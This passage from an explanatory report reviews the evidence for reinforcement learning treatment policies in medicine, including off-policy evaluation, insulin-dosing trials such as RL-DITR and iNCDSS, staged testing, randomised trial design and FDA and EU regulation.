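| All 6,805 stays | 6.2% | 5.7% | 0.5 (−0.03 to 1.05) | 3,168 |
| 2,152 stays that included either of the two states | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 2.8) | 550 |

Both reductions amount to about 35 deaths, so almost all of the estimated benefit comes from patients who passed through those two states. These patients were somewhat older and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why clinicians hesitated. If clinicians withheld diuretics from the sickest of them for reasons missing from the records, part of the estimated benefit is due to confounding. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk and call for prospective validation.

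Deferring also made it possible to evaluate the policy. On a day when the policy defers, its treatment probabilities equal the clinicians', so the importance ratio is 1 and the patient's weight does not change. Without deferral, no candidate policy reached an effective sample size of 10% of the validation data. Lee and colleagues also expect doctors to give more attention to advice that appears only when it matters. But the program uses its own value estimates to decide where treatment matters, so an error in those estimates can make it defer for patients who need a change in treatment.

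### Withholding advice and allowing override

PROP-RL makes no recommendation when the choice seems unimportant. A program can also hold back when the evidence is uncertain, for example by recommending a change only if the 95% interval for its benefit lies entirely above zero. An estimated gain of 0.3 points would pass with a standard error of 0.1 but not with one of 0.2. If the estimate is unbiased and the interval accurate, a change with no real benefit will pass at most 2.5% of the time. But a biased estimate from a large database can pass easily because its standard error is small.

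Clinician override lets doctors refuse a policy's advice, but whether they refuse bad advice depends on having the time, information and confidence to do so. Override also changes the policy that patients receive. An estimate that assumes doctors always follow the policy does not apply if they reject a third of its recommendations, especially if they reject them mostly in the sickest patients.

None of these mechanisms corrects a biased estimate of value. In the earlier severity example, the learned policy withheld a useful drug from everyone, with an estimated complication rate of 16% and a true rate of 25%. That policy gets through every automatic check:

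| Mechanism | Result |
|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | No safety rule forbids withholding an optional drug |
| Limit on departure from usual care | Doctors withheld the drug from half of the patients, so the choice is familiar |
| Complication rate of at most 20% | The estimate of 16% meets the limit, but the true rate does not |
| Silence when uncertain | The drug's apparent harm is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 17, so the program gives its advice |

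Letting doctors override the program can help because they can see how ill the patient is. Suppose they ignore its advice in severe disease and keep treating 80% of those patients, but follow its advice to withhold the drug in mild disease, where that seems reasonable. The complication rate is then 23%, which is better than 25% but worse than the 22.5% the doctors achieved without the program.

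## What have studies with patients shown?

Studies with patients can test whether doctors reject a policy's bad advice and follow its good advice, but there are very few of them. Of the 50 offline studies in Frost and colleagues' review, only three tested a policy prospectively in people, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data. Those 45 include the studies of Duramax, the warfarin policy and OVISS, whose external validation also used only records.

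The count isn't exhaustive. It leaves out the New York and Singapore diabetes studies, but both evaluated their policies on past records, so including them would lower the share tested in people. It also covers only offline learning, so it excludes programmes such as HeartSteps that learn while in use.

The three prospective studies were about insulin doses in hospital, brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and bladder training after prostate surgery. Only the insulin study tested drug treatment decisions learned from routine hospital records.

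### RL-DITR and insulin in hospital

Wang and colleagues built RL-DITR from the records of 12,981 inpatients with type 2 diabetes in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. The system combines a model that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin with a policy that is trained on those predictions to choose doses. Each day has seven decision points, before and after meals and at bedtime. The discount factor is 0.9 per point, which gives an effective horizon of ten points, or about a day and a half. Training also penalises doses that differ from those the doctors recorded, so the policy partly imitates the doctors. In the internal test records, its doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average.

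The glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L in the internal test records and 2.3 mmol/L in records from another hospital. An error of that size is enough to confuse a safe reading of 5.5 with hypoglycaemia. The reward is also the same for severe and mild hypoglycaemia, because any reading below 3.9 mmol/L scores −1. A very high reading scores −1 too. Safety depends more on imitating doctors, and on a doctor confirming each dose, than on the reward.

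In the first stage of testing, 15 physicians and the system each recommended doses for 40 past patients, and three specialists who did not know the source of each plan set the reference doses. The system's average error was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for those with four to seven years' experience, and 0.95 for senior physicians. This shows that the system can dose much like an experienced endocrinologist, but not that it can do better, because a better dose than the specialists' would count as an error.

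In a second comparison, at a non-teaching hospital, specialists preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in 64% of reviews, and in 66% when they repeated the reviews at least two weeks later. The reviewers in the first stage came from Zhongshan Hospital, which had also supplied part of the training data. If the second panel came from there too, its members may have preferred the system's plans because the dosing was good or because it resembled their own hospital's practice.

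Endocrinologists at Zhongshan then reviewed 40 of the system's plans for 20 current patients and judged about 70% acceptable. When they repeated the review after working with the system for at least two weeks, they adopted 77.5% of the plans, well above the adoption rate in the first review. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust. That is plausible, but doctors can come to trust a system more without its advice improving.

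In 2022, RL-DITR recommended insulin doses for 16 inpatients for up to five days. Their mean HbA1c was 8.8%. Doctors reviewed the recommendations twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, which met the goal the team had set in advance. The share of time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below 3.9 stayed almost the same, at 1.2% and 1.3%.

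These results don't prove a benefit, because the trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital to get their glucose under control. They ate standard meals, and staff measured their glucose seven times a day and adjusted their insulin accordingly, which tends to lower glucose whoever chooses the dose. Mean glucose fell by 2.5 mmol/L with RL-DITR. When calculating how many patients to recruit, Wang and colleagues had assumed that clinicians alone would achieve the same fall from a starting level of 11 mmol/L.

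An overlapping team had seen a larger fall in glucose with a different insulin system, iNCDSS. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) treated 23 inpatients for about seven days, also without a control group, and the patients' glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. The larger fall doesn't show that iNCDSS is the better system, because its patients were treated for two days longer and a before-and-after comparison can reveal little about the method behind the doses.

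The safety evidence is also limited. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but even if the true risk over five days were 17%, there would be about a 5% chance of no cases in a trial this small. The trial therefore rules out only very high risks, and the system could still be moderately dangerous.

### The randomised trial of iNCDSS

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 inpatients with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Shanghai hospitals to two groups. For five days, 75 patients received insulin doses that iNCDSS recommended and a doctor confirmed, while the other 74 received doses chosen by endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience. Glucose sensors recorded the results, but neither the patients nor the doctors could see the readings.

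| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 4.0% | 4.2% | −0.2 points (−2.8 to 2.4) |
| Time between 3.0 and 3.9 mmol/L | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Mean glucose before breakfast | 7.3 mmol/L | 7.9 mmol/L | −0.6 mmol/L (−1.2 to 0.0) |

Before the trial, the team decided to call the system *noninferior* if the interval ruled out a loss of more than 6 percentage points of time in range, about 86 minutes a day. The system met that standard. The interval runs from 39 minutes a day less in range than under the doctors to nearly two hours more, so the trial doesn't show that the system is better. If the true gain is 2.7 points, a trial would need roughly 590 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. The lower glucose before breakfast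 was one of many secondary results, which Ying and colleagues treat as exploratory.

The iNCDSS trial provides much stronger evidence than the RL-DITR trial, but iNCDSS is not a reinforcement learning policy. The trial report calls it AI-based. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, the algorithm is XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees to make a prediction, and its purpose is to "mimic the insulin dosage titration by senior endocrinology physicians". Chen and colleagues trained it on 38,406 insulin doses from 3,275 patients. It doesn't maximise a reward or plan ahead, so it is a form of behaviour cloning.

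Because iNCDSS copies senior doctors, it should do about as well as they do, and in the trial it did. The trial supports using software to recommend daily insulin doses on a specialist ward. It provides no evidence that learning from a reward produces better doses than copying doctors. A trial of RL-DITR against iNCDSS could test that directly.

The two systems are easy to confuse because they come from overlapping teams, both were in use at Zhongshan Hospital in 2022, and both reports describe an earlier or current "proof-of-concept" trial. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials that includes this trial, warns that "AI-assisted" covers many different computational methods. A reader who wants evidence on reinforcement learning has to check which algorithm each trial used.

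### Brain stimulation and bladder training

In deep brain stimulation, an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, to relieve the movement symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Standard devices stimulate continuously. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao and Feng, 2023) used past clinical data to train a controller that adjusts the strength of the pulses in real time. In tests with patients, it controlled symptoms as well as continuous stimulation did while using significantly less energy.

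Gao and Feng estimated the value of several controllers from past data and then compared the estimates with results in patients, which the insulin trials did not do. The estimates were accurate and ranked the controllers correctly. This is a rare success for off-policy evaluation outside a simulator, but the conditions were favorable. A controller that adjusts stimulation in real time makes many decisions in a short period, and their effects on symptoms can appear quickly, while the effects of a diabetes drug take far longer to show.

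The bladder-training study is closer to chronic care, because patients followed the advice at home for three months. Many men leak urine after surgery to remove the prostate, and pelvic floor exercises can help. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that adjusts each man's exercises, drinking and toilet schedule. The researchers built it with bladder diaries from 150 patients and tested it in 16 others, aged 61 to 74. The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the urine lost in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams.

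This study also had no control group, and incontinence after this operation often improves without an app. Eleven of the men had undergone surgery one to three months earlier, and the other five had undergone it three to six months earlier. Fan and colleagues note that symptoms typically last 3 to 12 months, so many of the men would probably have improved during the study anyway. The researchers present their findings as exploratory and don't conclude whether the app works.

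The reward makes it even harder to credit the improvement to reinforcement learning. It adds points when a man completes his exercises and keeps using the app, and subtracts points for abrupt changes and for approaching safety limits. Fan and colleagues deliberately left leakage out of the reward because it responds slowly and varies between men. The program was therefore learning how to keep men exercising, and the study can't show whether its adjustments did this better than a fixed plan. The diaries typically covered only three days per patient, too short to show how a longer exercise session affects leakage weeks later.

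The study is also less strictly offline than it appears. Fan and colleagues write that the program learned without exploration in patients, but also describe a rule that occasionally picks an option other than the one with the highest Q-value. That is exploration, even if the program doesn't learn from the result. The risk is small with pelvic exercises, where preset limits cap each change and a clinician reviews uncertain advice. Exploration with insulin would need much stronger justification.

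### The AI Clinician at the bedside

The AI Clinician, whose recommended sepsis doses led to the dispute over off-policy evaluation, has moved slowly towards testing with patients. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a first study in two stages. In the first, a silent trial, the system would process data from two National Health Service trusts without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. In the second, clinicians would see the recommendations and judge whether they were acceptable. The registration, Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, lists a planned enrolment of 15 patients and a planned end date of August 2024. It was last updated in October 2023, and its status is "unknown".

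According to Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, the first study showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors, which let the team connect the software to live records and check the system's safety in British patients. The second study would run the system in real time on bedside computers in four intensive-care units, with a planned total of 64 patients and doctors.

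For each recommendation, the doctor would record whether the dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, and whether the recommendation would change the prescription. The doctor would also record whether they would step in if a machine were about to give the dose. Their answers could show which recommendations doctors consider dangerous rather than just different from their own. The team would also record organ function and deaths, but without a comparison group these couldn't show whether the advice helped. The study's stated purpose is to prepare for a large randomised trial.

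There is no sign that the bedside study has begun. The Veeva trial listing with Imperial's description lists it as "not yet enrolling". Syfrah (2023), a website that tracks registered trials, gives the planned dates as February to June 2023 and the status as unknown, with no update since that February. More than three years after the planned end, and eight years after the original paper, neither registration reports a result, though an out-of-date registration doesn't prove that the study never took place.

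Researchers have also studied how doctors respond to AI treatment advice in experiments that treated no patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the AI Clinician's doses resembled those of real doctors and others because they did not. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* gave doctors safe and unsafe advice in a physical simulation of intensive care. The researchers designed the unsafe advice to be clearly inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel checked it. Real advice can be harder to judge, because a policy that improves on usual care must sometimes recommend what doctors would not have done, and doctors at the bedside may not be able to tell whether an unusual dose is better or harmful.

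### Algorithm, advice or joint decision?

The results of the brain-stimulation study reflect the algorithm, because the controller set the treatment itself. In the insulin trials, the algorithm's output went through a doctor before it reached the patient, so the results reflect both the algorithm and the doctor.

| Study | Reinforcement learning? | Patients given advice | Length | Recommendations adopted | Control group |
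|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No | 23 | 7 days | 97.8% | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | 16 | Up to 5 days | 90.2% | None |
| Ying and colleagues | No | 75 | 5 days | 98.9% | 74 patients under senior doctors |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | 16 | 3 months | Not reported | None |

A trial shows less about the safety of an algorithm on its own when doctors reject more of its recommendations. If 2 of every 100 recommended insulin doses were dangerously high and doctors rejected both, a trial would record no severe hypoglycaemia, although the algorithm alone would have caused some. Doctors rejected about one in ten recommendations from RL-DITR, more than enough to hide a problem like this. In the randomised trial, they adopted 752 of 760 recommendations from iNCDSS, so its results are close to a test of the algorithm's own doses. But the high adoption rate isn't independent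 evidence that the advice was good, because the protocol assigned those patients to receive the recommended doses unless a doctor objected.

In one experiment, doctors improved on poor AI advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with the original treatment of 6,928 sepsis patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

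An evaluation of the algorithm alone would therefore have understated how well these physicians did with it. However, the comparison doesn't show that the advice helped them, because they might have chosen at least as well without it. It also provides little evidence about doctors with less expertise. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL-DITR could be especially useful to junior doctors and those who don't specialise in diabetes, but these doctors may be less able to spot its mistakes than the endocrinologists who supervised its doses in the trial.

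A later trial at Zhongshan Hospital could test part of this. It is a randomised comparison of AI-assisted and doctor-chosen insulin doses in 140 patients on general wards, with completion planned for May 2026 (Syfrah, 2024). It was still recruiting at the last update, in August 2025. The registration doesn't name the algorithm, so even a clear result might not be about reinforcement learning.

The main limitation of the insulin trials as evidence about chronic disease is their short duration. Five days of treatment can barely change HbA1c and is too short to show an effect on heart attacks or kidney failure. Hospital care also removes much of the difficulty of treating diabetes, because staff provide the meals and give the injections. For outpatients, who manage both themselves, Wang and colleagues did only a retrospective check on 27 people.

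## What should be shown before a policy is used in care?

Trials with patients are slow and expensive, and a bad policy can hurt the people in them. Teams can find many faults earlier and at lower cost, while other faults appear only once a policy has been in use for some time. For a policy that recommends drugs for type 2 diabetes, a sensible order of tests would be:

| Stage | What the team does | Faults it can catch |
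|---|---|---|
| Clinical review | Doctors, pharmacists and patients go through the states, actions, reward and forbidden treatments | A reward that ignores hypoglycaemia |
| Checks of support | Analysts count similar patients who received each recommended treatment | Advice on kidney failure that comes from patients with healthy kidneys |
| Other sites and later years | Analysts repeat the evaluation on records from elsewhere and from recent years | Dependence on one clinic's habits or on an old list of drugs |
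| Subgroup results | Analysts estimate benefit and harm by age, sex, ethnicity and kidney function | Harm to a small group behind a good average |
| Silent trial | The policy runs on live data and nobody treating patients sees its advice | Late test results, wrong units, missing prescriptions |
| Early live use | A few doctors see the advice and decide what to do | Advice that doctors misread, ignore or follow without checking |
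| Randomised comparison | Chance decides which patients or clinics get the policy | An apparent benefit that came from unrecorded reasons for treatment |
| Monitoring | The clinic tracks advice, overrides and outcomes | Decline as drugs, patients and guidelines change |

The team often has to return to an earlier stage when a later one fails. For example, if the silent trial shows that HbA1c results reach the doctor two days after the visit, the team has to rebuild the patient state and check support again.

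### What the guidelines ask for

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) proposed that readers of a study ask whether the program had all the variables that influenced the doctors, how many patients the estimate really depends on, and whether the policy will behave as intended once it is in use. They concluded from the second question that past records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments. The diuretic policy PROP-RL fits that advice because it departed from usual care in only two patient states and kept a usable effective sample size. But the questions are for judging work on past records and give little guidance on testing a policy with patients.

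Zhao's evidence ladder of September 2026 has six rungs: formulation, identification (whether the records can support the comparison), estimation, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. The team checks coverage and causal assumptions before any learning, whereas many studies mention them afterwards as limitations. In stress testing, the team varies the reward, the assumed hidden confounding, the mix of patients and the clinic's resources, then reports the conditions under which the policy stops being acceptable. If small changes in the reward lead to very different policies, Zhao regards the problem as badly specified and accepts none of the policies.

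Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" for each study, which would list the share of decisions outside reliable support, results from at least two kinds of off-policy evaluation, the policies the team rejected during development, and the highest stage the policy has reached. By Zhao's labels, Duramax and OVISS have reached external validation and RL-DITR has reached assisted use. The card would make such differences obvious to a hospital manager who has read only the headline results. However, it is one researcher's proposal and has no pass marks, so a team could fill it in correctly while reporting an effective sample size of 3.

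Two reporting standards cover the later stages for clinical AI of every kind. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is for early live use. Researchers who use it report who the users were, how closely they followed the advice, any changes to the software during the study, errors and harms, and how easy the system was to use. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the general standard for reporting randomised trials. These include the version of the algorithm, how poor or missing input data were handled, how the output contributed to the decision, and an analysis of the algorithm's errors. Full reporting of this kind would help readers tell a reinforcement learning system such as RL-DITR from one that copies doctors, such as iNCDSS. Neither standard was designed for reinforcement learning, so a trial report could meet both and still leave out the reward and the discount factor, which Zhao's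 card would cover.

### Other hospitals and later years

Gottesman and colleagues warned that a policy may fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change. A simple cause is a difference in units. An HbA1c of 7% is 53 mmol/mol in the units that many countries use, and a program designed for percentages would treat this as an impossibly high 53%. Other causes are harder to spot. For example, if a clinic orders fewer tests, a missing result no longer suggests that the patient is healthy.

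Zhao points out that splitting patients at random into training and test groups conceals these problems, because both groups come from the same hospitals and years. A better test would train the policy on records up to 2022, say, and evaluate it on records from 2023 onwards at clinics that supplied none of the training data. The analyst has to re-estimate the clinician policy at each new site, because the old treatment probabilities would give the wrong weights.

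Good results at the new site don't fully test a treatment policy. A model that only predicts outcomes has to be accurate for patients treated as doctors treat them now, but a policy changes how patients are treated and therefore the conditions in which it must make later recommendations. A policy that steps up treatment at every visit will soon have to make recommendations for people on four drugs with an HbA1c of 6.5%, who may be rare in both hospitals' records. Zhao therefore treats how far a policy departs from usual care as a sign of how much of the intervention remains untested.

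Moving a policy between departments can matter as much as moving it between hospitals. A sepsis policy learned in intensive care comes from the records of patients whom doctors had already judged very ill and who were monitored around the clock. In an emergency department, many patients have had no fluids yet, the first lactate result may still be pending, and some patients turn out not to have sepsis. The intensive-care records contain few comparable decisions, so the team would have to check support again with emergency records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, warns that reinforcement learning results may not carry over to other settings or to changed practice, and calls for prospective tests with safety outcomes before anyone uses these models to guide treatment.

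### Why new drugs date a policy

In chronic disease, the most predictable change is the arrival of new drug classes. A program that learned from diabetes records ending before SGLT2 inhibitors became common cannot recommend these drugs if they are missing from its list of actions. Adding them to the list achieves little until the records contain enough patients who took them.

A new drug also changes the value of the older ones, because a Q-value includes the value of the best decisions available later. Suppose leaving treatment unchanged today has a reward of −1 and the best treatment at the next visit is worth 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 × 3 − 1 = 1.7. If a new drug raises the value at the next visit to 5, waiting is worth 3.5. A program that still uses 1.7 may add an older drug too soon.

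The patients' measurements also differ. SGLT2 inhibitors often cause a small early fall in estimated kidney function that is usually harmless. A program trained on older records could wrongly treat this fall as advancing kidney disease and recommend stopping other drugs.

Retraining on recent records solves only part of this problem. If the reward depends on complications over ten years, the newest decisions with complete outcomes are already ten years old. A reward based on HbA1c lets the program learn about new drugs within months, but HbA1c is a poor guide to benefits such as heart and kidney protection, which are major reasons to prescribe some of the newer drugs.

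### Who benefits and who is harmed

An average can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 10% of patients have a complication under usual care. A policy lowers the rate to 7.5% for 90% of patients but raises it to 12.5% for the other 10%, perhaps because that group has poor kidney function. The overall rate falls to 8%, so the policy looks like a success.

Subgroup estimates need their own confidence intervals, which are wide. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients has an interval about three times as wide as the whole cohort's, even if the weights are equally well spread. Zhao notes that a noisy finding of equal results does not show that a policy works equally well for everyone. It is more honest to report that the records are insufficient to tell how well the policy works for that group, and to withhold its advice for those patients until better evidence exists.

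Cautious algorithms can also preserve past differences in access to care. If doctors gave a new drug to 20% of well-insured patients and 2% of poorly insured ones, conservative Q-learning's penalty for always recommending it is about 12 times as large for the poorly insured. If the state includes insurance, the program may recommend the drug only for well-insured patients, even if it works equally well in both groups. The next set of records would then contain even fewer poorly insured patients on the drug. Removing insurance from the state may not help, because other variables may reveal it and insurance may have influenced both treatment and outcome.

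### Live data before live advice

Data in research databases are tidier than data in a working clinic. For example, a laboratory result may be available to the policy in every retrospective test but arrive too late to use in practice. A silent trial, in which the policy runs on live patient data but doctors don't see its recommendations, exposes such problems quickly. It also shows how often the policy recommends something forbidden, and specialists can review the cases where its recommendation differs from the doctor's decision.

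A silent trial needs enough visits to rule out an unacceptable rate of forbidden recommendations. If the policy makes none in 1,000 visits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). At that rate, a health system with 50,000 visits a year would have 150 forbidden recommendations a year. A silent trial can't measure whether the advice helps, because doctors don't see it and treat patients as they otherwise would.

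In early live use, a few trained doctors see the advice and stay responsible for the decision. The team should record each override with its reason, how long the doctor spent on the advice, and whether anyone had to correct the input data. Before the first patient enrols, the team should also set a stopping rule. For example, it could pause the study after a second case of severe hypoglycaemia among the first 50 patients. If each patient's true risk over the study were 1%, the chance of pausing needlessly would be 9%. If the risk were 6%, the chance of pausing would be 81%. This rule protects well against a dangerous policy, but it cannot reliably detect a rise in risk from 1% to 2%.

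### Choosing a randomised design

Suppose 10% of patients have a complication during the trial under usual care, and the team hopes that the policy will lower this to 8%. With individual randomisation, equal groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of patients in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.10\times0.90+0.08\times0.92\,\big]}{(0.10-0.08)^2} \approx 3{,}210$$

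The trial therefore needs about 6,420 patients, or about 8,000 if a fifth of them drop out. A trial of HbA1c would need only about 250 patients per group to detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 1.2. This helps to explain why researchers so often choose surrogate outcomes.

Two practical problems can raise the number of patients needed to detect a difference in complications. If the policy changes treatment for only half of the patients, a 2-point benefit among them is a 1-point benefit overall, which is harder to detect. And if the same doctors treat both groups, they may learn from the advice and apply it to patients meant to receive usual care. *Cluster randomisation* avoids this second problem by assigning whole clinics, but patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information. This multiplies the required number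 by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of patients per clinic and $\rho$ is the correlation between patients at the same clinic.

| Design and circumstances | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Individual randomisation, 10% against 8% | 3,210 |
| Individual, but a quarter of the usual-care patients get the policy's benefit (9.5% against 8%) | 5,570 |
| Clusters of 100 patients, with $\rho$ = 0.01 | 6,390 |
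| Individual, but the policy changes treatment for only half the patients (10% against 9%) | 13,490 |

With these figures, cluster randomisation needs fewer patients only if more than about 30% of the usual-care group would otherwise get the policy's benefit. It would require 64 clinics in each group.

Policies that stay close to usual care are easier to evaluate from records but harder to test in a trial. PROP-RL was estimated to reduce mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, and a trial would need about 35,000 hospital stays per group to detect that difference. Enrolling only patients in the two states where the policy's recommendation differed from most clinicians' choices would be much more efficient.

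Even a large trial provides little information about small subgroups. In a trial with 3,210 patients per group, a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the patients would have about 321 in each group. If the policy raised the subgroup's complication rate by 2.5 percentage points, the margin of error would be about 4.9 points, so the trial would probably not detect the harm.

A screen that appears at each visit may prompt doctors to reconsider a prescription, whatever drug the screen recommends. To separate this effect from that of the learned policy, a trial could add a third group of doctors who see a simple guideline rule on the same screen.

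A sequential multiple assignment trial compares treatment rules by randomizing patients more than once. For example, researchers could randomly assign 1,000 patients on metformin to one of two second drugs, in equal numbers. After six months, they could randomly assign patients still above target either to add a third drug or to replace the second. This would compare four treatment rules, two for each second drug. If 40% of patients on each drug were above target, each option would have 100 patients per second drug. Researchers could learn a policy from the results, but they would need another trial to test the software with doctors free to override it.

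Zhao recommends *micro-randomised* trials for some digital programmes. These randomise the same person hundreds of times, for instance to a walking suggestion or none, and measure what happens soon afterwards. They suit messages with brief effects but not the choice of diabetes drugs, because a drug started at one visit still affects HbA1c at the next.

### Imitating a trial with past records

Before running a trial, researchers can try to imitate it with health records. This approach is called *target trial emulation*, and Hernán and Robins have done much to develop it. Researchers write a protocol for the trial they would like to run, including who is eligible, which treatment strategies to compare, when follow-up starts, what the outcome is and how to analyse the data. They then follow the protocol as closely as the records allow.

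The protocol prevents a common timing error. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a study and 100 have a heart attack in the first six months. Doctors then give half of the remaining 900 a drug that has no effect, and 10% of each half have a heart attack in the next six months. An analyst who compares everyone who took the drug with everyone who didn't finds heart attacks in 45 of 450 treated patients (10%) and 145 of 550 untreated patients (26%). The drug seems to prevent most heart attacks only because patients had to get through the first six months without one to receive it. In the emulated trial, follow-up starts at six months for both groups, and both rates are 10%.

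Studies that sort patients by how often their doctor agreed with a policy can make the same error, since a patient must stay alive and under care to build up a record of agreement. Emulation would remove that error, but not confounding by indication or the shortage of matching patients. To emulate a trial of a policy over twelve visits, the analyst usually stops following patients when their care departs from the policy and gives more weight to those who remain. This is again importance sampling with very few patients. Emulation is therefore most useful for testing one or two important decisions within a policy, such as starting a statin above a certain level of risk.

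### Watching a policy in use

A fault can show within days in the mix of drugs that the policy recommends, the share of missing inputs or the rate of overrides. If one recommendation suddenly becomes more common after a laboratory changes its units, someone should switch the advice off. Zhao asks for named responsibility, conditions that trigger a review and a way to return to the previous version.

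Long-term harm is much harder to detect. In a clinic with 500 patients and a true complication rate of 10%, chance will move the observed rate by up to 2.6 points in either direction in most years, so a 2-point rise would not stand out. Pooling data from many clinics reduces the noise, but the rate may also change because the patients are older or the winter was worse. Keeping some randomly chosen clinics on usual care for longer gives the monitoring team a comparison.

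Using the policy also changes the records from which the next version will learn. Suppose doctors used to give drug A to 60% of a group and drug B to 40%. The policy recommends A, and doctors now follow it 95% of the time, so the share of patients on B falls to 5%. If B later turns out to be better, it will take longer to detect this from the new records. The clinics kept on usual care reduce this problem because they continue to add records of patients on B.

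### The rules in the United States and Europe

In the United States, the main legal question is whether the software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January, explains four criteria in federal law. Software falls outside the device rules only if it meets all four:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
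2. It works with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record or in clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently.

A diabetes policy that uses laboratory HbA1c and past prescriptions could meet the first two criteria, but one that reads a continuous glucose monitor could not. Under the third criterion, a ranked list of treatment options can qualify, but a specific treatment directive does not. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In type 2 diabetes, several options for a second drug are often reasonable, so a policy that recommends only one would probably not qualify for this exception.

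The fourth criterion is probably the hardest for reinforcement learning to meet. The agency recommends a plain description of the algorithm, its data and its validation, and asks for relevant details about the individual patient, including missing inputs. In one of its examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies is a device because the doctor cannot see the full study reports or which studies best match the patient. A neural network's Q-values are even harder to trace to evidence a doctor can read. The criterion also excludes urgent decisions because doctors have too little time to review the advice. An hourly vasopressin rule like OVISS would therefore very likely count as a device. An insulin calculator that patients use themselves also counts as one.

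The distinction between a list and a directive is a weak safeguard, because the same Q-values can produce one recommendation or a ranked list of five, and a busy doctor may take the first item either way. The guidance warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Software that falls outside the device rules may also reach patients without any FDA review of whether it works, so "not a device" does not tell a hospital that the software is safe. The guidance is not binding, although the law behind it is.

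Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a device maker can describe planned changes in its original application, along with the methods for developing, testing and introducing them and an assessment of their effects. If the agency accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. Yearly retraining with the same drugs and fixed tests seems well suited to such a plan. Adding a new drug class does not seem well suited, because the maker would have to say in advance how it will validate advice about drugs with few recorded outcomes.

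The European Union regulates medical AI through its device rules and the AI Act, which requires measures such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

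The later date applies to most treatment policies because the medical device regulation is one of the Annex I laws. A system falls into this category if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the amendment removed only machinery from this part of the high-risk regime, so medical devices remain in it. The duties may change again before they start, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

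Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption could discourage makers from updating a policy, and an old policy may leave out the best new drugs. The device rules still apply to medical software during the delay. The amendment also lets makers test AI covered by the Annex I laws in real-world conditions before it goes on the market, subject to safeguards.

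### Trial first or staged release?

The main argument for requiring a randomised trial is that the evidence available before one is weak. The estimated gains are often small, and unrecorded reasons for treatment can make a policy with no benefit appear to produce gains of that size. Monitoring without a comparison group would probably miss a 2-point rise in complications. In ACCORD, a diabetes trial, more patients died on the treatment that lowered HbA1c more, so a policy that improves HbA1c could still cause harm. Trials also become harder to run once a tool is in general use, because doctors who trust it may be unwilling to randomise patients to care without it.

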